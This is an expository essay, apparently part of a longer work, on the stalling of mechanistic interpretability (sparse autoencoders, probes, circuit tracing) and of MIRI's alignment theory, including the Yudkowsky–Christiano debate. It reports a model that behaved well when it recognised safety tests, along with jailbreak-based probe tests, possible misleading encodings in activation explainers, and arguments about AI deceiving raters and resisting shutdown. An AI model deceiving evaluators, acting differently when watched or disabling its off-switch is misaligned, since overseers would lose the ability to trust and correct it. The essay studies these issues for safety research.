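In October 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and features for how understandable they were, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. These results persuaded many researchers to work on autoencoders.

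In May 2024 Anthropic moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the team amplified the feature, the model claimed to be the bridge. In June OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

| Model | Features | What the autoencoder missed |
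|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 4,096 | 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
| One-layer model | 131,072 | 5.5% of the layer's contribution |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | Up to 35% of the variation in activations |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text like a model trained with a tenth of the computation |

The rows use different measures, and the choice matters a great deal. To get the 21 per cent, Anthropic compared the damage from inserting the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the layer's output. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that such comparisons obscure how much is lost, and Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, agreed that they make the share recovered look misleadingly large. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 7.0 without the layer and to 2.5 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has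 then recovered 90 per cent of the layer's contribution. But under the 2020 scaling law, a model trained with about 1/87 of the computation would also have a loss of 2.5. Bushnaq also pointed out that these tests insert an autoencoder at only one layer. Explaining how features at different layers interact requires several at once, and their errors can add up.

Some of the activity that the autoencoders failed to capture was clearly meaningful. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60 per cent of them in its largest autoencoder. About two thirds of that autoencoder's features never became active. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) notes that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones missed. More features therefore help, but Anthropic estimated in 2024 that finding all of them with its then-current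 technique would take far more computation than training the model had. If so, the technique was limited by the amount of computation realistically available, even though nothing ruled out a complete list of features in principle.

### DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether an autoencoder's features are useful. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported the results of testing autoencoders on a practical task.

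The task was to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. It also made some requests harmless without changing the alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. The important test used 3,850 messages from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

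The rival method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They thought a classifier that used only a few readable features would be better at ignoring these patterns and so do better on unfamiliar messages.

Instead, the linear probe outperformed the autoencoder features. The team scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random harmful message above a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of message and over 0.99 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they did well on new messages of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about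 half the gap.

A separate experiment partly explains why. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar messages and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly in new situations, where safety monitoring most depends on it.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless training messages contained questions. The team fixed this, which also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws too. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which autoencoders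 looked promising until someone tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why their prediction had failed. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly, which better training might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not help. They were no longer sure that a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task, which makes the failure weaker evidence of a limit than it first appears.

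They gave more weight to the accumulated failures, since other groups had reported disappointing results in probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Suppose a valuable tool would lose 60 per cent of such comparisons and a poor one 95 per cent. One loss raises the probability that the tool is poor from 50 to 61 per cent, and four independent losses raise it to 86 per cent. The four failures here were not fully independent, because several of the projects used autoencoders from the same DeepMind collection, but together they are still stronger evidence than a single failure.

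The team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so it did not claim to have found a limit. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small sets of features inside larger ones, had already reduced one of the issues, feature absorption.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case

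In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that more than a decade of work had produced little insight into how AI systems behave, and that the assumption behind that work was wrong.

"The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability," a 2025 essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, bases part of its case on the field's history. It lists methods that excited people and then disappointed them, including images that strongly activate a neuron, maps of the pixels that influence a decision, and sparse autoencoders. It also cites DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, which traced how the model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The study took months, and its explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with others.

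The other part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument would apply even to a new field. They doubted that anyone could compress a large model's parameters, which can fill a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They compared models to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose behaviour people can't usefully predict by following each small part. They recommended working from the top down, by studying and learning to control patterns across many neurons that correspond to things like honesty.

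The historical record looks worse measured in years than in work. In a 2025 interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If the field grew at a constant percentage rate from 5 people to 300, they did about 360 researcher-years of work, nearly 90 per cent of it in the second half of the period. In the model of unknown difficulty, with the same assumptions as before, failure after that much work lowers the probability that an approach can reach its goal from 50 to 38 per cent. This is a larger drop than for the failures with the worm but a smaller one than for Cyc. The longer history that Hendrycks and Hiscott use also includes methods that never tried to recover a network's mechanism. Some of these map the pixels that influenced a network's decision, and their failure is only weak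 evidence about whether people can find out how the network reached it.

Defenders could also point to circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. The team replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with more readable substitutes, trained in a similar way to autoencoders, and traced which features activated which others. When the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to the answer, Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the explanation, because changing an intermediate step produced the result the explanation predicts. But Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse.

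The argument about compression is harder to answer with examples, and Google DeepMind's later view partly accepts it. The team suspects that networks contain some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. If so, a complete explanation may be far too long for anyone to read, though a partial one could still reveal, for example, that a model recognises a test. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument therefore counts strongly against seeking a complete explanation, but much less against seeking a partial one. They also assume that a person has to read the explanation. AI agents now do parts of this work and could get through a much longer explanation, though people would then have to trust the agents.

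In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks wrote that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 agenda for safety research because of his doubts. He deserves some credit for judging early, but leaving a subject off an agenda doesn't identify which result researchers will fail to get, so it is a much weaker prediction than Chollet's forecast about ARC.

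### Were the neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposed that the field had been trying to solve the wrong problem. He had helped find the first published example of superposition, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. The last layer of the image network they had studied had looked almost entirely unreadable. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

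Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated functions turned out to share a history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

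If he is right, the trouble with autoencoders came from an auxiliary assumption, that people have to untangle a network before they can read it. The stall would then count against autoencoders but hardly at all against explaining networks by their parts. His figures for Qwen are preliminary, though, and depend on how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it and on what he counts as one job. He also works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, which shows that the idea has attracted interest but not that it is correct.

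testingthewaters describes a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Under the 2020 scaling law, that is like training with about 56 per cent of the computation, a far smaller loss than OpenAI measured with its autoencoder on GPT-4. The models and procedures differ, so this is only a rough comparison. And a short list of active neurons is not yet an explanation of what they do together. testingthewaters suggests checking whether the explanations still work on jailbreaks, on nonsense, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. They should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone who simply reads the prompt can.

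### The change of goal

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and had begun to work on problems whose solutions might help make advanced AI safe, using whatever method worked. It now judges progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for the problems it expects in future ones. One example is uncovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

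Google DeepMind's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction for this recognition from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did not beat this much simpler method. The result calls for some caution because the direction might also contain concepts that cause misbehaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts that it did.

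The Google DeepMind team also recommends a time limit on exploratory work. It aims for two weeks, with at most one extension, after which researchers should find a task that tests their idea or move on. Feyerabend's complaint about time limits applies here, since a good idea may need a little longer. In the comments, one researcher objected that nobody could have planned the work of Newton or Darwin like this. The team accepts that the largest discoveries may come from undirected work and wants part of the field to continue it. Two weeks without a result is weak evidence against an idea, so the rule makes more sense as a way to allocate time than as a way to judge what is possible.

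A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while the need for partial answers had grown. Anthropic's models had been involved in real security incidents, and investigators wanted to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

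Lindsey is more optimistic about translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description takes the place of the list of features in a sparse autoencoder. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

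Here too, good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the training does not directly reward truth. The two copies could learn to use wording that carries information for them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and that the first copy may invent thoughts the model never had. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

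Even an accurate translation would not meet the original goal. It would show what a model represents at one moment but not how the model arrived at that representation, and the translator is itself a large network that nobody fully understands.

### A limit or a deadline

Teams may abandon a goal because they think it is impossible or because they expect to run out of time. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a model's mechanisms can be fully explained. If they can, the team expects the work to take 20 years on average, with the same chance of success each year. A less confident team might start at 30 per cent.

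| Chance that a full account is possible | Chance of getting one in 30 years | Chance of getting one in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 13% |
| 30% | 23% | 7% |

Halving the team's confidence halves its chance of success, while cutting the time from 30 years to 5 reduces that chance by a factor of about 3.5. A team could therefore have a good reason to leave the method without ever becoming more pessimistic about it, so the change of goal is only weak evidence of a limit.

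The teams' writings point to both reasons. Google DeepMind gives considerable weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years. But it was disappointed by the results of ambitious work, and says it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Lindsey puts more emphasis on urgent needs. Neither team claims to have shown that a full account is impossible. Asked whether it was "just giving up", Google DeepMind answered "Maybe?" and conceded that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

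That openness distinguishes the change from what happened at Cyc, where Lenat kept the goal but changed the target date. It also differs from a degenerating research programme, in which every failure is explained away, because DeepMind reported that one of its own predictions had turned out false. But adopting a new goal can hide a lack of progress on the old one. If a linear probe catches harmful messages, interpretability researchers have met a practical goal without explaining any mechanism. That success would not be evidence that the original aim was achievable, and a failure of Anthropic's monitors would not be evidence that it was unachievable.

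Better evidence could come from researchers without deadlines, such as those at universities, who can spend ten years on a network that no company uses. *AlgZoo*, a collection introduced in January 2026, contains networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted at the time. Lack of time or computing power would be a poor explanation for failing to interpret networks that small. If researchers can explain such networks completely, they can measure how fast the work grows with network size. If the work grows much faster than the network, the method could work in principle and still be useless for a model with a trillion parameters.

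The size of the unexplained part would also be useful evidence if researchers measured it in the same way as they scaled up. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's activity is unexplained, and every tenfold increase in the number of features removes a fifth of what remains. Getting down to 5 per cent would take about 100 million times as many features. That would be a limit today, but it would weaken as computation became cheaper. If the unexplained part instead levelled off at 20 per cent however many features researchers added, cheaper computation would not help, and the problem would be the method or the assumption that activity divides into features at all.

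AI agents can do years of human work in much less time, so they may soon allow a more direct test of whether ambitious interpretability has progressed slowly because of a shortage of time and labour or because of the limits of the approach. If thousands of agents work on it and the unexplained part of a model's behaviour shrinks quickly, the shortage was the main problem. If they do the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years and still can't predict how a mid-sized model will respond when someone changes its internal activity, lack of time will no longer explain the failure.

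## MIRI's research and the difficulty of alignment

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic decided that one kind of research was going too slowly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, came to treat its own slow progress as evidence about the whole problem of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. MIRI had worked for years on a mathematical theory of alignment. It gave up on its main line of research in 2020, and by 2024 it thought that nobody was likely to solve the problem before AI became smarter than people.

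### A theory of reliable agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By MIRI's own account, from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community of people concerned with risks from AI. Mathematical research became its focus only in 2013, so it did less research than its long history suggests.

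MIRI studied agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Textbook models usually put the agent outside its environment, as a chess player sits outside the board. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, much smaller than that world, and able to change itself. In its 2014 agenda, excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI called for reliable designs for such agents and ways for them to learn what to value. It argued that theorists could do useful work before anyone had built the systems.

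Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of its research in *2018 Update* as "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect its theorems to tell engineers what to build. Soares gave the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have given a good answer to a child who asked what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞. Georg Cantor later supplied concepts that any student can now learn. The aim is reasonable, but it has no benchmark, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the work had stalled.

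### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result deals with uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. Let A be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, a true statement follows from any other statement, so if A is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if A is true, a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before working out the digit.

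Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, solved part of this problem by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent is a price of 30 cents. While a theorem prover slowly settles one statement after another, traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, buy and sell shares at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without bound while its possible losses do not. A logical inductor is a process that sets prices no such trader can exploit.

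Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents as n grows. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares takes in 15 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for the prover to settle the earlier digits before it sells more. Its profits then grow without limit, which the definition rules out, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The same reasoning applies to any pattern that a fast program can find.

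Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do this. It sets each day's prices so that a growing pool of traders can gain almost nothing from that day's trades. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists 12 properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have, many of them proposed decades earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues had designed their definition to guarantee two of them, and the other ten followed from it, which is a good sign that the definition captures something important.

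The algorithm was still far from a theory of reliable agents. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it wastes resources, does not decide what to think about, and has its good properties only in the long run. They said it was "not intended for practical use". It also covers only what a reasoner should believe. The theory would have to cover what an agent wants and how its makers can be sure of that.

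MIRI had trouble predicting which parts of the theory would advance. In 2016 it expected significant progress on how agents could learn values and tolerate errors, but little on how they could reason about more capable successors. The opposite happened, and MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) counted this as several failed predictions.

### From new directions to policy

MIRI (2016) announced that it would divide its time between its original agenda and a second one aimed at machine learning. The next year it shifted much of its effort again. Soares's 2018 account describes a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks. MIRI hoped to find a method that was about as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and align. The work involved building software to test ideas, and Soares thought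 good engineers could speed it up, whereas the older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. These are three of the five possible explanations for the stall in the example of the invented laboratory's prescription reader. Soares also said the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. Some staff moved on, and others tried to rescue the project. MIRI continued its older theoretical research on a smaller scale.

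MIRI announced at the start of 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Later that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was where MIRI had most to offer in the longer term.

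Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve. Hiring was harder. MIRI aimed to add ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, but its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three so far and expected six to eight by the end of 2019.

### Yudkowsky's case

The simplest argument from this history is that able people tried for years to solve alignment and failed, so the problem must be very hard. Yudkowsky also has other reasons for thinking so, which he set out in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

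Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking alignment is difficult is that people may get only one chance. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a sufficiently powerful AI has the wrong goals, it could kill everyone before they can correct it. They therefore have to train an AI while it is weak and hope its good behaviour lasts as it becomes stronger. He thinks this is unlikely, because new abilities bring new options, and some problems may appear only once a system is dangerous.

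He also argues that training a system toward a goal does not give it that goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Wrong predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely resembles the intended one. If human raters supply the reward, a system may do best by deceiving them.

MIRI's theoretical work ran into difficulty with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for making coffee and nothing if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers award 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they award exactly 10, it is indifferent between the two outcomes and has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky writes that MIRI "tried and failed"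 to find a coherent formula for an agent that neither resists being switched off nor seeks it.

Soares's 2018 account adds a reason to expect theory to arrive too late. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so companies may be able to build very capable AI by trial and error, without the concepts needed to align it.

Yudkowsky thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could align a superintelligence in about six months. He compares the missing ideas to the rectified linear unit, a simple function that made deep networks much easier to train when it replaced the sigmoid. In the terms used for earlier cases, he expects a long stall rather than a limit, and he thinks there is little time to get past it.

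Most of these reasons would be just as strong if MIRI had never existed. Their strength depends largely on how closely evolution resembles the training of a neural network. Evolution is the only known case of an outer selection process producing general intelligence, and a single case provides limited evidence for a general conclusion.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had worked on alignment at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could disempower humanity and that no plan at the time was very likely to work without a lot of revision. But *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) objects that Yudkowsky's confidence rests largely on his own experience of the problem, when society had spent very little effort on it. Christiano also thinks MIRI would probably have failed at most problems that established fields routinely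 solve, so its failure with corrigibility "is not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable.

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano depends on how likely MIRI was to find a good formula for corrigibility if one existed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one exists. By Bayes's rule, MIRI's failure to find one lowers that probability to 47 per cent if MIRI had a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing formula, and to 17 per cent if it had an 80 per cent chance. Yudkowsky and Christiano can agree on everything MIRI did and still disagree about how good it was at this kind of research.

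A commenter under the 2024 announcement raised a related objection, guessing that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar assumptions. The commenter noted that physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they shared the idea of absolute rest. MIRI did change direction more than once, but Soares described the directions begun in 2017 as closely continuous with the earlier theory, so the failures were not independent.

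MIRI started its mathematical programme years before the Transformer, and in its 2017 to 2020 project it tried to avoid neural networks trained by gradient descent, which companies have since used to build the leading systems. The failure of this research is therefore weak evidence about whether people can align systems of that kind. Yudkowsky can reply that he is at least as pessimistic about those systems, but he would have to support that claim with his other arguments.

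### MIRI's effort in researcher-years

MIRI's budget gives a rough upper bound on its research effort. Mathematical research was its main work for about eight years, from 2013 to 2020. If MIRI had spent $7.7 million a year, and each researcher-year cost an assumed $200,000 including support staff and offices, it would have paid for about 300 researcher-years. The true figure must be lower, because MIRI was smaller in the early years and also paid for other activities. Ten researchers working for the whole period would amount to 80 researcher-years.

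The table applies the model of unknown difficulty, again starting from a 50 per cent chance that the approach can reach its goal.

| Assumed difficulty, in researcher-years | Probability after 80 without success | Probability after 300 without success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 35% | 21% |
| 10 to 100,000 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 to 1 million | 50% | 47% |

MIRI's failure to solve alignment is quite informative to someone who thinks a small institute should have been able to solve it, but someone who compares alignment to a whole branch of science will learn almost nothing from it. The history doesn't show which view is right.

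Yudkowsky's claim, though, is about whether success will come in time, and failure so far is stronger evidence about that. Suppose that the approach can work and that total effort will reach 1,300 researcher-years before the deadline. If the difficulty is between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success in time falls from 53 per cent at the outset to 25 per cent after 300 researcher-years without success. If it is between 100 and 1 million, the chance falls from 28 to 18 per cent. In the second example, most of the pessimism comes from the initial assumption about difficulty, not from MIRI's lack of success.

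The model also assigns no value to logical induction, because it ignores partial progress. As in Wu's example, failure may come from a bad idea or a hard problem, so MIRI's record cannot support a strong conclusion about both its approach and the difficulty of alignment.

### Would more people have helped?

Work on simulating the worm suffered from a shortage of people and money, but Yudkowsky does not think the same is true of alignment theory. He wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise", because researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He also doubted that famous scientists from other fields would do much better, since they had proved themselves in fields where results were easy to check.

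Part of the difficulty is that the work is hard to divide. Soares expected some confusions to become solvable only after others had been cleared up. If a third of the work has to happen in sequence, ten times as many people can at best finish in 40 per cent of the original time, and no number of people can finish in less than a third of it. Soares had also said that the new directions could absorb more engineers, but adding them would not have shortened the sequential part.

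Judging the results may be an even greater obstacle. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, and that reviewers accept 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. They then accept 8 good proposals and 198 bad ones, so only about 4 per cent of the accepted proposals are good. Ten times as many researchers would produce ten times as many proposals of both kinds, so that share would stay the same. Better reviewers would help more in this example, because accepting only 2 per cent of the bad proposals would raise the share to 29 per cent.

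Christiano thinks that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it, and he sees no reason for alignment to be an exception. His case is good for proofs and experiments but weaker for the choice of what to prove. Anyone with the right training can check the theorems about logical inductors, but whether the definition brings people closer to a safe AI is a matter of opinion.

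From 2018, MIRI kept most new results private, partly because it feared they might help others build more powerful AI and partly so that its researchers could think freely. Soares acknowledged that this would make it harder to attract researchers and get useful criticism. As with Cyc, secrecy makes the failure weaker evidence against the approach, since outsiders cannot check whether the theory was flawed or the team carried it out badly.

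More people could still have helped by starting from different assumptions, as the commenter who counted 10 to 20 people recommended. This would not have required anyone to divide up MIRI's own programme, though funders would still have had to recognise good ideas.

### Theory and language models since 2025

MIRI has largely left the field to others. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned communications work and research on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. Its fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, but *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports later gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Given MIRI's change of focus, this funding will not provide evidence on whether its mathematical programme needed more resources.

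Other theorists have kept producing partial results. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment, which others can extract from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but it holds regardless of how the agent was trained. The same year, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a design for corrigible agents. It splits the agent's reward into five parts and ranks deference to people above the task, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh deference. Nayebi proved guarantees for this design, but they depend on the system learning each part of the reward accurately, which Yudkowsky considers the main difficulty.

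AI could now do much of this work. Systems that can prove difficult theorems could presumably have worked out the consequences of the logical induction criterion very quickly. They would help less with deciding which definitions matter, unless they are also good at judging that.

Language models have meanwhile become fairly good at doing what people ask. This is some evidence that alignment is easier than MIRI thought, as many people conclude, but it is weak because Yudkowsky expects the worst problems to appear only in more capable systems, so he could have predicted well-behaved chatbots too. Christiano complains that a view like this is hard to test, and he has asked Yudkowsky for predictions on which the two would differ.

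Safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly support both Yudkowsky and Christiano. The model misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that good behaviour under observation may not carry over to other situations. But researchers found the problem in a model that was not yet very dangerous, as Christiano had said they would be able to.

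Researchers could test Yudkowsky's argument more directly by applying the same alignment method to several generations of models and measuring how often each misbehaves in situations unlike its training. His argument implies that the method should eventually break down as the models become more capable. If misbehaviour kept falling instead, that would be stronger evidence against his argument than MIRI's failure is for it, although it could not rule out a breakdown in a system more capable than any tested.
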